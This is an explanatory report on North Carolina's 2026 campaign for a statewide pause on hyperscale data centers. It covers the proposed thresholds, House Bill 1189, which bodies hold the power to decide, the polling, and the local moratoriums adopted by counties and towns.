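# The call for a statewide data center moratorium in North Carolina

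## What was asked for in October 2026, and who can decide it

On October 13, 2026, four North Carolina groups asked state lawmakers to pass a two-year moratorium on hyperscale data centers. The groups were Piedmont Environmental Alliance, Yadkin Riverkeeper, No Data Center Rural Hall and the Carolina Federation (Moody, 2026, *Environmental, political advocates call for data center moratorium in NC*). A data center is a building or campus of computers that store and process data, including to train and run AI models. "Hyperscale" is the industry's word for a very large one. A moratorium is a temporary legal halt on accepting or approving applications for a kind of development.

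Piedmont Environmental Alliance and Yadkin Riverkeeper are environmental nonprofits from the Winston-Salem area, and the Carolina Federation is a political organizing group. No Data Center Rural Hall is named after a small town in Forsyth County, north of Winston-Salem, where Drox Group has proposed a data center called Project Iron Spur. In *The Fight Against Power Plants and Data Centers*, Eastman counted at least three proposals in the Yadkin River's watershed (Rural Hall, Statesville and Salisbury) that had won or were seeking a rezoning. A rezoning is a local government's decision to change what owners may build on a piece of land. She also linked the proposals to two gas-fired power plants that Duke Energy, the state's dominant electric utility, wants to build on the Yadkin.

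### A month of press conferences

The October 13 call was one of a series that, by organizers' count, had reached six counties by the end of the month. Taylor (2026), in *Chatham County Leaders and Environmental Activists Call for Statewide Data Center Moratorium*, listed them as Vance, Forsyth, Richmond, Durham, Buncombe and finally Chatham. The calls were made at press conferences rather than by votes of county boards, although organizers described the counties themselves as calling for a statewide pause. Forsyth's commissioners had rejected a local pause about two weeks before October 13, after the county attorney warned of legal challenges, as Laissle reported in *Forsyth rejects data center moratorium proposal over legal concerns* (2026).

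Residents of Vance County, on the Virginia border, were already fighting a proposal for a site on Highway 158 Business in Henderson. In their *Petition for a One-Year Moratorium on Data Centers in Vance County*, they object that the site is close to homes and churches and complain of a lack of transparency from the developer, Natelli Holdings. Data center development is further along in Richmond County, whose event came between those in Forsyth and Durham. Amazon announced a $10 billion data center there in 2025, and WSOC-TV's *Neighbors split on proposed third data center for Richmond County* (2026) described another possible project, which the city of Rockingham values at $1.2 billion.

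The Durham event took place on October 21 at CCB Plaza, downtown. Clean Water for North Carolina's announcement, *Durham Press Conference*, presented it as a call from residents, workers and water advocates for a pause so that the state could pass regulations. The announcement also warned voters about two tax amendments on the ballot that the organizers thought could cut data centers' taxes further. An Asheville event, for Buncombe County, followed within the week.

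The Chatham County event, held on October 28 at the Pittsboro Community House, has the fullest public account. The Haw River Assembly, a river-protection group, organized it. The speakers included Emily Sutton, the group's Haw Riverkeeper; Crystal Cavalier-Keck of the Occaneechi Band of the Saponi Nation; and Amanda Robertson, chair of the county's board of commissioners. Outside, people chanted and carried art from Paperhand Puppets.

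The requests went to different parts of state government. The October 13 groups asked the legislature for a law. The speakers in Pittsboro asked Governor Josh Stein to act, and Taylor described their request as a moratorium on data center construction, without the word "hyperscale." NC WARN, a climate and energy watchdog that has long opposed Duke Energy, is running a parallel campaign also aimed at Stein. Its calls for a moratorium date to June, according to *Statewide Ads Press NC Governor to Freeze Data Center Development* (Heilman, 2026). The group added a petition in October and a video ad in November. The ad replays Stein's remark that he was "damn excited" about Amazon's Richmond County plans.

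The petition, *Demand a Moratorium on Data Centers in North Carolina*, asks for much more than the October 13 request. It calls for a two-year halt on "any and all new and proposed data centers," with no minimum size. It also asks Stein to end state tax incentives for data centers, stop Duke Energy from recruiting them, make developers disclose critical information promptly, and set up a decision process that gives weight to the communities developers target.

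Activists had asked for even more earlier in the year. In March, the North Carolina Environmental Justice Network (NCEJN) hosted a two-day convening in Greensboro, attended by more than 60 members of advocacy and community groups. Atwater (2026) reported that they agreed to work toward a statewide ban on hyperscale data centers and cryptocurrency mining. NCEJN's *how to organize against AI data centers* (2026) lists three goals that won a majority vote: the ban, a unified statewide movement, and "new leadership by 2028." But the network's Rania Masri, who led the convening, also told Atwater that the state needed a pause until it had guard rails in place, so activists were already using both "ban" and "pause." Belinda Joyner, an organizer from Northampton County, wanted a moratorium of five or ten years.

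In June, advocates took their appeals to the General Assembly, where they spoke alongside Rep. Maria Cervania, a Wake County Democrat, as Zhu reported in *Community leaders sound alarm over environmental justice* (2026). BizFayetteville published residents' demands that lawmakers ban new data center construction, repeal the industry's tax incentives and stop Duke Energy from raising rates to pay for data centers. A two-year moratorium on only the largest sites is the mildest of these demands.

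Local governments were also debating their own pauses. Atwater counted at least four in late March, and NCEJN had counted 25 counties, towns and cities by June 15. In the week of the October 13 call, Guilford County's commissioners delayed a vote on a six-month pause because residents thought it was too short, as Laissle reported in *Guilford County delays data center moratorium* (2026).

### How large is hyperscale?

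Developers and utilities usually size data centers by the electricity they draw, in megawatts (MW). A megawatt is a rate, one million watts. To get the amount of energy a site uses, you multiply the rate by time. A site that drew 300 MW around the clock would use, over the 8,760 hours of a year:

300 MW × 8,760 hours = 2,628,000 megawatt-hours

That is about 2.6 million megawatt-hours, or 2.6 terawatt-hours. Central Pines Regional Council's *Defining Data Centers* (2026), a guide for local governments in the Raleigh-Durham area, compares this to the yearly electricity use of about 250,000 American homes. The figure is an upper limit, since a real site will not run at its full rating every hour.

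The guide describes hyperscale data centers as campuses of several buildings, with thousands of servers, that serve the major cloud and technology companies. Older ones typically connected to the grid at 20 to 50 MW. Utilities now receive requests for campuses of 300 to 1,000 MW, which the guide attributes to AI. Training a large AI model spreads one calculation over many thousands of chips that use a lot of power. The chips must keep exchanging results, which is a reason to put them in one place. Running the finished models for millions of users takes additional chips.

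The North Carolina proposals fall mostly in between. NCEJN (2026) put their average at 212 MW and their total at 3,388 MW or more. Those figures imply sixteen projects, but ten others had disclosed no figure, so the true average could be different. The presentation's megawatt figures are safer to use than its comparisons with homes. It equates 212 MW with about 152,000 homes but Rural Hall's 250 MW with only 82,000, and these can't both be right. At Central Pines' ratio, Rural Hall would match roughly 208,000 homes.

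No agreed threshold defines a hyperscale data center. Rockefeller Institute (2026), a policy research center in New York, uses a count of at least 5,000 servers, but electricity use varies widely between servers. An ordinary server draws a few hundred watts, while one full of AI chips can draw ten kilowatts or more, so 5,000 servers could draw two or three megawatts or more than fifty. Legislators have mostly used megawatts instead, but they haven't settled on a number. Of the 14 state moratorium bills that the institute tabulated in June, ten set a threshold, ranging from 1 MW in Virginia to 100 MW in four other states. House Bill 1189 in the North Carolina General Assembly also uses 100 MW, measured by the load a facility is designed for. In August, Greensboro's city council took up a 120-day pause for sites above 10 MW, according to WFAE's *Greensboro, Randolph officials take steps to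 address data centers* (2026).

Durham County's nine-month moratorium is based on floor area. It stops new data centers and expansions beyond 100,000 square feet, according to Jones's *Durham Board of County Commissioners Approve Data Center Moratorium* (2026). In Sound Rivers' *Riverkeeper* (2026), Samantha Krop, the Neuse Riverkeeper, called the exception for smaller buildings a loophole. She argued that a data center of 100,000 square feet can draw as much as 100 MW, and that many definitions of hyperscale start at 40 MW. ABC11's *Durham residents call for stricter data center pause* (2026) reported that residents went back to the commissioners in September to ask for a stricter rule.

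Krop's figure of 100 MW looks high but not unreasonable. The Rockefeller Institute gives the power and floor area of three proposals in New York State: 300 MW in 500,000 square feet at Tonawanda, 200 MW in 250,000 at Ilion, and 635 MW in about 1.45 million near Massena. At those densities, a building of 100,000 square feet would draw between 44 and 80 MW. So a data center could stay within Durham County's limit and still be hyperscale by the 40 MW standard, though probably not by the 100 MW one. Floor area is an especially poor guide to the power draw of AI data centers, because their equipment packs so much computing into each square foot.

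The table applies each test to a 60 MW data center in a building of exactly 100,000 square feet and to the 250 MW proposal at Rural Hall.

| Test | Where it comes from | 60 MW, 100,000 sq ft | Rural Hall, 250 MW |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 servers or more | Rockefeller Institute | Probably covered | Covered |
| Above 10 MW | Greensboro's proposed pause | Covered | Covered |
| 40 MW or more | "Many definitions," according to Krop | Covered | Covered |
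| 100 MW or more | House Bill 1189 | Not covered | Covered |
| Above 100,000 sq ft | Durham County's pause | Not covered | Covered, at any likely density |
| No minimum | NC WARN's petition | Covered | Covered |

The choice of threshold therefore mainly affects mid-sized sites and developers who could split a project into pieces, and makes little difference to Rural Hall or the average proposal in the state. Krop said that two proposals already under way in Durham County would together exceed 100,000 square feet. Montgomery County, Maryland, addressed project splitting by applying its 25 MW threshold to groups of facilities taken together, according to S&P Global.

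### Who decides what

A local moratorium pauses the permitting of data centers. Gates County's *Data Center Moratorium* bars the county for one year from accepting, processing or approving rezonings, special use permits or most building permits for data centers. The City of Charlotte's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) describes a similar pause. Charlotte's pause began on June 8 and was set to last 150 days, but on October 26 the city council extended it to as late as October 18, 2027.

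Towns and counties can do this because they control land use under Chapter 160D of state law. They decide whether a field may become an industrial site, and they can demand site plans and deadlines before approving a project. They do not control the power supply. Public Radio East's *Durham County approves a nine-month moratorium on large data centers* (2026) includes the remark that the county has no enforcement powers over electrical usage. The power supply falls under the state Utilities Commission, which sets electricity rates and approves power plants for regulated utilities such as Duke Energy. It also oversees how those utilities plan for very large customers and recover the cost of serving them.

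The General Assembly, the state's legislature, writes the laws that govern both local governments and the commission, and it sets the state's tax incentives. It can widen or narrow local powers. In 2024, for instance, it barred local governments from "down-zoning" land, meaning reducing what owners may do with it, unless all the affected owners consent in writing. It could also pass a statute halting state and local permits together, as House Bill 1189 proposes, which is the kind of act the October 13 groups wanted.

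The governor signs or vetoes bills and appoints the heads of state departments, including Commerce and Environmental Quality. The Department of Commerce recruits employers to the state. In October, NC WARN demanded records from the department and the governor's office on any help they gave Duke Energy in attracting data centers. The Department of Environmental Quality rules on pollution permits. Its *Public Hearing* announced a session in Rockingham on air permits for Amazon's Richmond County campus and for changes at the Duke Energy plant that would support the campus. The state has less say over water. Large users must register and report their withdrawals, but, as Atwater explained, only large groundwater users in 15 eastern counties need permits.

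Governors in other states have used their powers both to block and to impose data center moratoriums. Maine's Janet Mills vetoed one in April because it made no exception for a project already under way at a former mill. In New York, Kathy Hochul imposed a one-year moratorium by executive order, which lawyers were discussing by late July, according to *Communities Fear the Toll of Data Centers* (Melnitsky, 2026). NC WARN wants Stein to use his "authority and political power" for a two-year moratorium. He plainly has the political power, but whether he has the authority depends on North Carolina law, not New York's.

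## The case for a two-year statewide pause

Supporters of a statewide pause argue that a county that turns down a data center can still be harmed by it if it is built elsewhere. A utility spreads the cost of new power plants and lines across its territory, so a connection in one city can raise bills throughout the region and often across state lines. *Enact a Statewide or Regional Moratorium on Data Center Development*, a guide from the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, starts from this argument. The argument also applies to rivers, which cross county lines. The three proposals in the Yadkin's watershed are in three different counties, so each board of commissioners votes on one site without anyone voting on all three together.

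In North Carolina, the argument about bills centers on Duke Energy, which wants to spend $63 billion on gas and nuclear plants in the Carolinas. In NC WARN's *As Data Center Scandal Grows, You Must Ban Duke Energy Monopoly* (2026), an open letter to Governor Stein, director Jim Warren argued that Duke is creating the demand it says it must meet. He quoted its chief executive, Harry Sideris, telling investors that a recruiting team works "7 days a week, 24 hours a day" to sign data centers faster. If Warren is right, a pause would also remove the reason for many of the new plants. The quotation shows that Duke works hard to get these customers, but not how many would have come anyway. NC WARN claimed in *Data Center Scandal Grows* (2026) that most developers would not otherwise have come to the state, but gave no evidence for this.

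Supporters say local pauses aren't enough, because a developer who runs into one can try the next county. AI Now calls city and county moratoriums important but warns that they may push projects into places with weaker protections. Jon Sanders of the John Locke Foundation, a free-market think tank, opposes moratoriums but raised a similar concern in Carolina Journal's *Local data center moratoriums may carry statewide consequences*, saying that a local pause might delay a project or push it next door. He concluded that pauses are the wrong tool because they don't reduce demand for power, while AI Now concluded that the pause should cover a larger area. Neither named a project that had moved. By Carolina Journal's count, more than 30 local governments in North Carolina have adopted pauses since February, which leaves most of the state's 100 counties without one.

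The argument about timing is stronger, in part because mistakes are hard to undo. The 2024 law against down-zoning makes it hard for a county to reverse a rezoning. Anne Harvey David of the Southern Coalition for Social Justice told Atwater that a county "cannot walk that back if the results are disastrous." Her group is suing Stokes County, where commissioners voted in January to rezone more than 1,800 acres for a data center whose operator and size were unknown. Power plants are also hard to undo. Michael Craig, who studies electricity systems at the University of Michigan, told Atwater that customers pay for what a utility builds whether or not anyone uses it. The state may therefore be unable to reverse an early approval, but it could still approve a project after a two-year pause if the developer remained interested. Supporters of building doubt that developers would.

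Meanwhile, most of the statewide rules don't exist yet. The House passed some in Senate Bill 730, but the bill has sat in the Senate Rules Committee since June 8. The Center for Progressive Reform, a progressive policy group, argues in *Many States Are Moving to Regulate Data Centers* that even this bill would be too weak, and it prefers a moratorium. It objects that water assessments would remain mostly optional and that the state would only study a large-load tariff, a special set of prices and contract terms for customers who use very large amounts of electricity.

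The last complaint, according to NC WARN, is that officials use nondisclosure agreements and trade secret claims to keep residents from learning about projects in time to influence them. Heilman (2026) reports in *NC WARN Files Public Right-to-Know Demand Over AI Data Centers* that the group requested the state's recruiting records on October 1, but conceded that it had no straightforward way to make Duke Energy, which the public records law doesn't cover, disclose its own spending. A pause would give residents more time but would not by itself give them more information.

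### House Bill 1189

Lawmakers already had a bill that followed most of this reasoning. Reps. Donnie Loftis and Bill Ward, both Republicans, and Pricey Harrison, a Democrat, filed House Bill 1189 on April 30, 2026. LegiScan's *Bill Text* (2026) lists 12 Democratic and three Republican sponsors, so the bill had support from both parties but not much from Republicans, who control the legislature.

The North Carolina General Assembly's *Datacenter Transparency Act* (2026) would have barred every state agency and local government, including the Department of Environmental Quality and the Utilities Commission, from issuing "a permit, certification, or approval for the siting of a datacenter" from August 1, 2026, to August 1, 2028. The bill covers facilities designed for a load of 100 MW or more and counts their cooling, backup power and other supporting equipment as part of the facility. It has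 no rule for deciding when several neighboring buildings count as one facility.

House Bill 1189 would have stopped agencies from issuing approvals but not from accepting applications, whereas Gates County's pause stops both. Under the bill, developers could have prepared and filed applications during the two years, then received approvals in August 2028 if the legislature had not acted by then.

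During the pause, the North Carolina Collaboratory, a research body at the University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill, would have studied the effects of data centers, including those in other states. The bill assigns it a partner for each group of questions:

- With the Utilities Commission and its Public Staff, the agency that represents customers in rate cases, it would study demand on the grid, the expansion needed to meet it, and the effect on other customers' rates.
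- With the Department of Environmental Quality, it would study water supplies, wastewater plants, and air quality and noise within three miles of a data center.
- With the associations that represent the state's towns and counties, it would study property values within three miles of a proposed site.

The Collaboratory could add other matters, but the list contains almost nothing that could count in a data center's favor. It omits jobs and local tax revenue, which come up only in the second half of the bill, on tax exemptions. To keep its state sales tax exemptions, a data center would have to apply for a certificate every year and report its number of employees, average wage, local taxes and local incentives. The Department of Commerce would use five years of this data to estimate how much revenue the state had lost.

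The tax provisions would do little to reduce secrecy. The companies would send their figures to state departments, mostly after they had begun buying equipment, which is too late for the figures to be used in a rezoning hearing. The bill does not address nondisclosure agreements.

The bill never got a vote. House leaders sent it to the Rules Committee on May 5, and the UNC School of Government's *Datacenter Transparency Act* (2026), a page that tracks the bill, lists no action after that. Lawmakers instead repealed one of the industry's tax breaks, the sales tax exemption for electricity. The bill will expire with the current General Assembly at the end of the year, so the law the October 13 groups want will require a new bill in 2027.

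### Why two years?

NC WARN's *Demand a Moratorium on Data Centers in North Carolina* gives only a general reason for a two-year pause, that data centers are spreading faster than anyone can study their effects. The dates in House Bill 1189 provide a better one. The Collaboratory's report was due on December 1, 2027, 16 months into the pause. The remaining eight months would have included the legislature's 2028 session, which would normally start in the spring. A one-year pause would have ended four months before the report was due. An 18-month pause would have ended in February 2028, after the report was due but before lawmakers returned to act on it.

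The schedule would still work if lawmakers delayed every date by a year. The report would arrive in December 2028, just before a new General Assembly convened in January 2029, and the pause would end that August.

Parts of the study probably need 16 months. The rate questions depend on Duke's long-term plan, and NC WARN said in June that the Utilities Commission would take at least six months to rule on it. To study the effect on water supplies, researchers need at least one full summer, when rivers run low and cooling demand peaks. To measure an effect on property values, they need home sales from before and after a data center arrives, which is a good reason to look at older sites in other states.

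The budget is less convincing. The bill provides $200,000, or $12,500 for each month of the study. That could pay for a careful review of existing research and perhaps some new analysis, but not for much air and noise monitoring around real sites. A review alone could be done faster. The Center for Progressive Reform considers the university "pro-AI" and would rather have the study done by researchers who work with the affected communities.

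Lawmakers could order the study without a pause. The argument for doing both is that the findings would otherwise come too late for projects that agencies approve during the study.

Others have proposed different lengths. According to NC WARN's letter, the Public Staff recommended in June that the Utilities Commission impose a one-year pause on new data centers and scrutinize contracts for later ones. A Public Staff recommendation would be notable support from outside the activist groups. But in its own news release, NC WARN attributes the call for a moratorium to one expert on the Public Staff, so it is safer to treat it as that witness's view. Belinda Joyner proposed five or ten years, far longer than the study requires, to give her community time to prepare.

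### A campaign with three demands

Activists have been asking, sometimes at the same time, for a temporary pause passed by the legislature, a freeze ordered by the governor, and a permanent ban.

The groups that met in Greensboro in March all wanted to slow the industry down, and they agreed to work toward a ban, but they didn't all want the same outcome. Steph Gans of Clean Water for North Carolina told Atwater that she hoped for a strategy to make sure any development was fair to communities and "a sound investment," which assumes that some development will happen.

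On June 18, more than 520 organizations from 48 states, including NCEJN and 25 groups from North Carolina, asked Congress for a nationwide moratorium on approving and building hyperscale data centers (NCEJN, 2026). A new national coalition started the same day to share resources among state and local campaigns. Rania Masri of NCEJN used the occasion to call for "enforceable regulations," so she, at least, seems to see a moratorium as a way to get them.

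The petition in BizFayetteville's *Hundreds call on NC General Assembly* (2026), from the end of June, goes further and demands a statewide ban on new data centers of any size, with no end date. Its supporters also raised a labor argument, which studies of water, noise or electricity rates would not address. Elijah Wittmeyer Balthazar, a lab technician in Fayetteville, said that AI threatens to replace workers and that the fight against data centers is the same as the fight for workers' rights.

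NC WARN has concentrated on the governor, with its June letter and the records request, petition and video ad in the fall. The petition had 327 verified signatures by mid-October. Announcing the ad on November 10, Heilman called on Stein to "freeze current data center development," which could include projects already under way.

| Demand | Who would act | What it would cover | When it would end |
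|---|---|---|---|
| Pause by law | General Assembly | Sites of 100 MW or more, under House Bill 1189 | On a date in the law |
| Freeze by the governor | Governor Stein | All new and proposed data centers, under NC WARN's petition | After two years |
| Permanent ban | General Assembly | All new data centers, under the June petition | Only if lawmakers repealed it |

Supporters of the first two demands can point to Maine and New York. Maine's legislature passed a bill to freeze approvals above 20 MW and create a council to recommend policy, but the governor vetoed it. The law firm McGuireWoods warned developers in *Maine's Near-Miss on Data Center Moratorium Is Wake-Up Call to Industry* that the vote still mattered because states were now making decisions that used to belong to local planning offices. New York Governor Kathy Hochul acted by executive order while still negotiating broader legislation.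 Axios' *New York offers Democrats a roadmap for data center fight* (2026) suggested that other governors might copy her.

The case for a pause doesn't justify a ban, because it rests on the claim that the state doesn't know enough yet. People who make that claim have to accept that the study might support building data centers, while people who want a ban think they already know enough. Someone can sensibly support a pause as a first step toward a ban, but that gives opponents a reason to doubt that the pause would end after two years.

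### What the polls say

Polls show that most Americans don't want a data center nearby, and that opposition has grown quickly. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* (2026) reports that 61% of 1,320 adult citizens surveyed in June and July opposed new data centers "in their area", up from 49% in a survey that ended in March. Only 14% were in favor, and majorities of both Democrats and Republicans were opposed. In Politico's *Poll* (2026), which specified a distance of three miles, opposition rose from 28% in January to half in October.

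The Washington Examiner's *Majority of Americans oppose AI data centers being built in their areas* (2026) reports that Gallup's figure was already higher in March, at about seven in ten. The difference may come partly from the answer choices. A quarter of Annenberg's respondents said they neither supported nor opposed construction, whereas nearly all of Gallup's took a side.

North Carolinians have moved in the same direction. Elon University's *Elon Poll* (2026) for March found 44% of 800 adults opposed to a large data center in their community and 24% in favor. The university's July poll, also of 800 adults, found 53% opposed and 20% in favor. Each poll has a margin of error of about 4.4 points, so the nine-point rise in opposition is probably real. *Poll Shows Public Concern Over Energy Costs & Data Centers*, from the conservation group NCLCV, reported 48% of the state's voters opposed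 and 33% in favor, with opposition at 52% in the counties most affected.

But people can oppose a data center nearby without wanting to halt construction statewide, and poll results on a broader halt depend heavily on the alternatives offered in the question. Heatmap, a climate news outlet, found majority support for a nationwide halt, and KFGO carried similar results from the consultancy Milltown Partners. *Data Center National Polling* (2026), a survey for Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), which campaigns for AI regulation, found much lower support. In North Carolina, SurveyUSA reminded people of both benefits and drawbacks before asking what the state should do, according to WSOC-TV's *WSOC/WRAL poll finds North Carolinians are split on data center development* (2026).

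| Poll | Sample | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heatmap | National | Support for a nationwide halt to new construction | A majority in favor |
| Milltown Partners, in KFGO | National | Support or oppose a moratorium on new construction | 49% support, 16% oppose, 27% neither |
| ARI | 2,202 registered voters, July 17–19 | "Clear rules" or a moratorium on all new data centers | 57% rules, 23% moratorium |
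| SurveyUSA, in WSOC-TV | North Carolinians, October 7–11 | What approach the state should take | 43% for at least some development, 42% against |

In the SurveyUSA poll, 37% wanted the state to allow data centers but make them pay the full cost of their energy, water and infrastructure, and 29% wanted it to oppose any more of them. This seems to favor statewide rules over a pause. ARI's result does too, but the poll's wording made the rules more appealing. It described them as bringing transparency, community input and protection against higher bills, and it presented the moratorium with no time limit, size threshold or study. None of these polls included a question about a pause like the one in House Bill 1189, which had a time limit, a size threshold and a study, and was meant to produce rules.

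## The case for pausing county by county

Cities and counties don't have to wait for the General Assembly. A board of commissioners can hold a hearing and stop taking data center applications within weeks, and dozens of local boards have done so. Many of their pauses are much shorter than the two years the October 13 groups want from the state, and residents often object. In mid-October, Laissle reported, such objections led Guilford County's commissioners to postpone their six-month pause.

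The county had started on new rules well before then. Guilford County's *Regular Meeting Agenda* (2026) for its planning board's July 8 meeting includes a draft "text amendment" on data centers, for review and comment only. A text amendment changes the wording of a zoning code, unlike a rezoning, which changes the map. A pause that began in mid-October would have lasted until mid-April 2027, nine months after the planning board was due to see the draft. That is probably enough time to revise an existing text, hold a hearing and vote, but the schedule would be much tighter if residents want the county to start again.

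The delay also lets developers keep applying under the current rules until Guilford's commissioners adopt a pause. The board could have passed the six-month pause and extended it later, as Charlotte did with its own. But residents had some reason to want the longer pause from the start, because a board that loses interest can let a short one expire.

Even a long county pause would leave gaps, because counties generally control zoning only outside city and town limits. Greensboro, the county seat, has considered its own pause for larger sites only. Council member Crystal Black called it a "balanced solution" that would keep the city's "economic momentum going," according to WFAE. High Point, the county's other large city, also makes its own zoning decisions.

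### Zoning codes that leave data centers out

Local officials mostly defend their pauses by pointing to their zoning codes. A code divides a place into districts and lists what owners may build in each. Some uses are allowed "by right," which means staff must approve any application that meets the written standards. Others need a special use permit, which requires a hearing. If the code doesn't list data centers, staff have to decide whether one counts as a warehouse, an office or something else, and the standards for those uses probably include little about cooling noise or backup generators.

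Boiling Spring Lakes, a small town near the coast, adopted a year-long pause in June without having received any proposals. Town manager Gordon Hargrove told Carolina Public Press (2026) that the town acted mainly because its ordinances don't address data centers. A staff report from the Town of Hillsborough (2026) describes the same gap there. Charlotte's code covers data centers, but in a category broad enough to include both telephone switching systems and server farms, according to the City of Charlotte.

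Kasey Moraveck, an attorney at the Southern Environmental Law Center, suggested that Northampton County's commissioners require special use permits for data centers and allow them only in heavy industrial districts, Atwater reported. Residents and officials would then get a say on each project, and the buildings would stay away from farms and homes.

The argument about outdated codes is weaker for projects that need a rezoning, as many of the largest do, because commissioners can reject a rezoning without adopting a pause. A pause matters more on land already zoned industrial, where a developer may not need the board's approval. It also lets a board set standards for data centers before it has to judge its first one.

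A local pause generally can't stop a project that already has its approvals. In Charlotte, two data centers planned for the east side prompted a campaign for a pause. The Charlotte branch of the Party for Socialism and Liberation knocked on doors near one of the sites, and member Dana Alhasan said many residents hadn't heard of the project. The campaign won a unanimous council vote, but both projects could continue. Rowan County's one-year pause came too late to affect a 400-acre Edged Energy project.

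The towns that paused data center development before anyone applied to build may have been the most sensible. Jon Sanders of the John Locke Foundation told Carolina Journal that he doubted local pauses would have much practical effect, since few places have enough power, water and land for a data center. He is probably right about many of these towns. But pausing early means a town will have rules ready if a developer does apply, and if none does, the town has lost only some staff time.

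### Who should decide what fits?

Officials also argue that residents should decide what belongs in their county. Davie County adopted a one-year pause in July. Explaining his vote, Commissioner Mark Jones said that rural Davie, one of the state's smallest counties, didn't need a 600-acre industrial campus of any kind, "whether they're making widgets" or running a data center, according to Laissle (2026). A statewide study of data centers' effects couldn't settle whether such a campus belongs in a particular county.

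Local limits also differ in ways a single state threshold wouldn't account for. Hillsborough's mayor, Mark Bell, told Carolina Public Press that the town has very little spare water and sewer capacity and couldn't support a hyperscale data center. A 50 MW site would have fallen below House Bill 1189's threshold but might still be too large for Hillsborough, depending on how the operator cools it.

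The trouble with county pauses is that they don't apply inside town limits. While Rowan County was adopting its pause, its county seat, Salisbury, was preparing for a data center run by Flexential, a Colorado company. On June 2 the city council changed its development ordinance at the developer's request to let developers apply to build data centers there, subject to limits on size, noise and water use. Anne Little, the city's community engagement director, said the change was a framework and not an "open door." Residents just outside Salisbury may still feel they had little say in a project close to them.

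Cities and counties also have limited power to write their own rules. The Charlotte Ledger's *Data center pause highlights growth debate* (2026) noted in June that state law limits how Charlotte can regulate land use for data centers, and that some bills in the legislature would give local governments more authority. A city could finish its study and find that it lacks the power to adopt the rule it wants.

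### More than 30 pauses

The count of more than 30 local pauses dates from August. The total has probably grown, since Durham County and the town of Cary adopted theirs late that month. Laissle counted at least 12 counties with pauses in July, so towns and cities appear to make up a large share of the total.

Carolina Journal described the pauses as lasting from several months to a year, but some are longer. Cary's lasts 18 months, according to WFAE (2026). WFAE also listed pauses in Raleigh and elsewhere around the Research Triangle. The table shows seven of the best-known decisions and proposals.

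| Place | Length | Vote | End date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guilford County | Six months, proposed | Commissioners delayed the vote in October | Would depend on adoption |
| Greensboro | 120 days, proposed, for sites above 10 MW | Council voted unanimously to hold an August 17 hearing | Would depend on adoption |
| Alamance County | 12 months | 5–0 | August 17, 2027 |
| Surry County | Two years, after an initial 60 days | Unanimous | Summer 2028 |
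| Northampton County | 32 months | Unanimous | About January 2029, counting from the vote |
| Charlotte | 150 days, then an extension | Unanimous for the first 150 days; council approved the extension on October 26 | October 18, 2027, at the latest |
| Raleigh | Six months | Adopted | April 6, 2027 |

Boards with very different politics have passed these pauses without a dissenting vote, including those in Orange County, which is heavily Democratic and announced a 6–0 vote in April (Orange County, 2026), and Alamance County, where the board is mostly Republican. The McDowell News reported in *Commissioners OK 6-month data center moratorium* that McDowell County's commissioners were also unanimous. In Harnett County, dozens of residents spoke at the hearing and none opposed the pause, according to Weaver's *Harnett County Imposes Moratorium On Data Centers*.

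House Bill 1189 had much less Republican support, likely in part because a local pause is easier for people who like data centers to support. In July, most of Alamance's commissioners seemed to favor data centers, according to The Alamance News' *Commissioners appear willing to consider data center moratorium*, but they could still vote for a pause because they wanted rules in place first. Surry's county attorney, Howard Jones, similarly said in WFAE's *Surry County enacts 60-day data center development moratorium* (2026) that a pause "doesn't mean that you're saying you're not going to allow data centers."

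Some county boards have refused to adopt a pause. Forsyth's proposal failed over legal concerns, Laissle reported. Stokes County's commissioners rejected the pause their planning board had recommended, according to WHQR's *Stokes commission rejects six-month data center moratorium* (2026).

### Six months, a year or longer?

Alamance County decided in one evening how long its pause should last. Before the August 17 hearing, county attorney Rik Stevens had drafted a resolution for a six-month pause, with deadlines to make sure the county used the time. Many speakers wanted one to two years instead. Steve Carter, the board's vice chairman, suggested a year, and commissioner Ed Priola seconded him. Stevens then extended his timetable to fit, according to The Alamance News' *Commissioners decide*.

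The final resolution gives deadlines in days, which work out to roughly these dates:

- **December 15, 2026 (120 days):** The county must have cataloged its existing regulations, set out the infrastructure considerations and identified what it lacks to accommodate a data center.
- **February 13, 2027 (180 days):** It must have consulted departments and agencies about electricity, water and wastewater, roads, emergency response, backup generators, noise and stormwater.
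- **April 14, 2027 (240 days):** Planning staff must present their suggestions for new rules.
- **August 17, 2027:** The pause ends, and commissioners must have decided which rules, if any, to adopt.

On this schedule, a six-month pause would have ended only days after the consultations, although Stevens had originally fitted his benchmarks into six months. The longer pause will give commissioners four months after they receive the staff's suggestions, enough time to hold hearings and send a draft back for changes.

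Stevens also told the board that using the pause to ban data centers indirectly would risk a lawsuit. "It is not a pause for the sake of taking a pause," he said. Pam Thompson, the commissioner who had asked for the pause, said she would rather ban data centers permanently. Her colleagues said they wanted to control them, and Sam Powell noted that the state already had more than 100. The county had not yet received a proposal for its rural areas, so a year-long pause would not delay any known project there.

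In Northampton County, residents worried more about whose interests the staff served than about how fast they worked. The meeting documents for May 4 showed that commissioners planned to vote on a 12-month pause. Belinda Joyner, the organizer who had earlier called for a pause of five or ten years, asked why they were holding a hearing if they had already decided. She also delivered a petition with about 300 local signatures. The board voted unanimously that night for a 32-month pause.

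Much of the problem in Northampton was that residents distrusted the draft rules the county already had. Alfred Kwasikpui, a retired judge, said that the planning board had voted in March to create a committee to help write the ordinance. The committee still didn't exist by the board's April meeting, but the planning director and a board member had drafted ordinances anyway. Kwasikpui called the drafts favorable to developers and said they would allow clusters of data centers that could overwhelm the county's substations and aquifers. Under the drafts, only county officials would sit on a community benefits committee. A short pause might have given the county time to pass those drafts but little time to replace them.

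The county's record made this worse. Commissioner Melvetta Broadnax Taylor said that during an earlier pause on solar development, "we didn't do due diligence," and she wanted to know who would make sure the work got done this time. Commissioner Keedra Whitaker saw no point in approving a one-year pause "that we'll have to go back and extend." She argued that a longer one would show residents that the board was committed to them. That is a reasonable way to regain some trust, but it doesn't answer Broadnax Taylor's question, because a county can neglect the work during a 32-month pause as easily as during a 12-month one.

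Some residents also complained about nondisclosure agreements, which they said had shut them out of earlier negotiations with industry. Derrick Bennett, the county's economic development director, replied that the agreements protect companies' proprietary information and incentive offers, and that revealing too much too soon could scare off investment. He added that the board must discuss and approve the final agreements in open session. By then, though, officials and the company may have been negotiating for months. Commissioners promised an advisory committee that would include residents, and it would help more if it met before a developer arrived.

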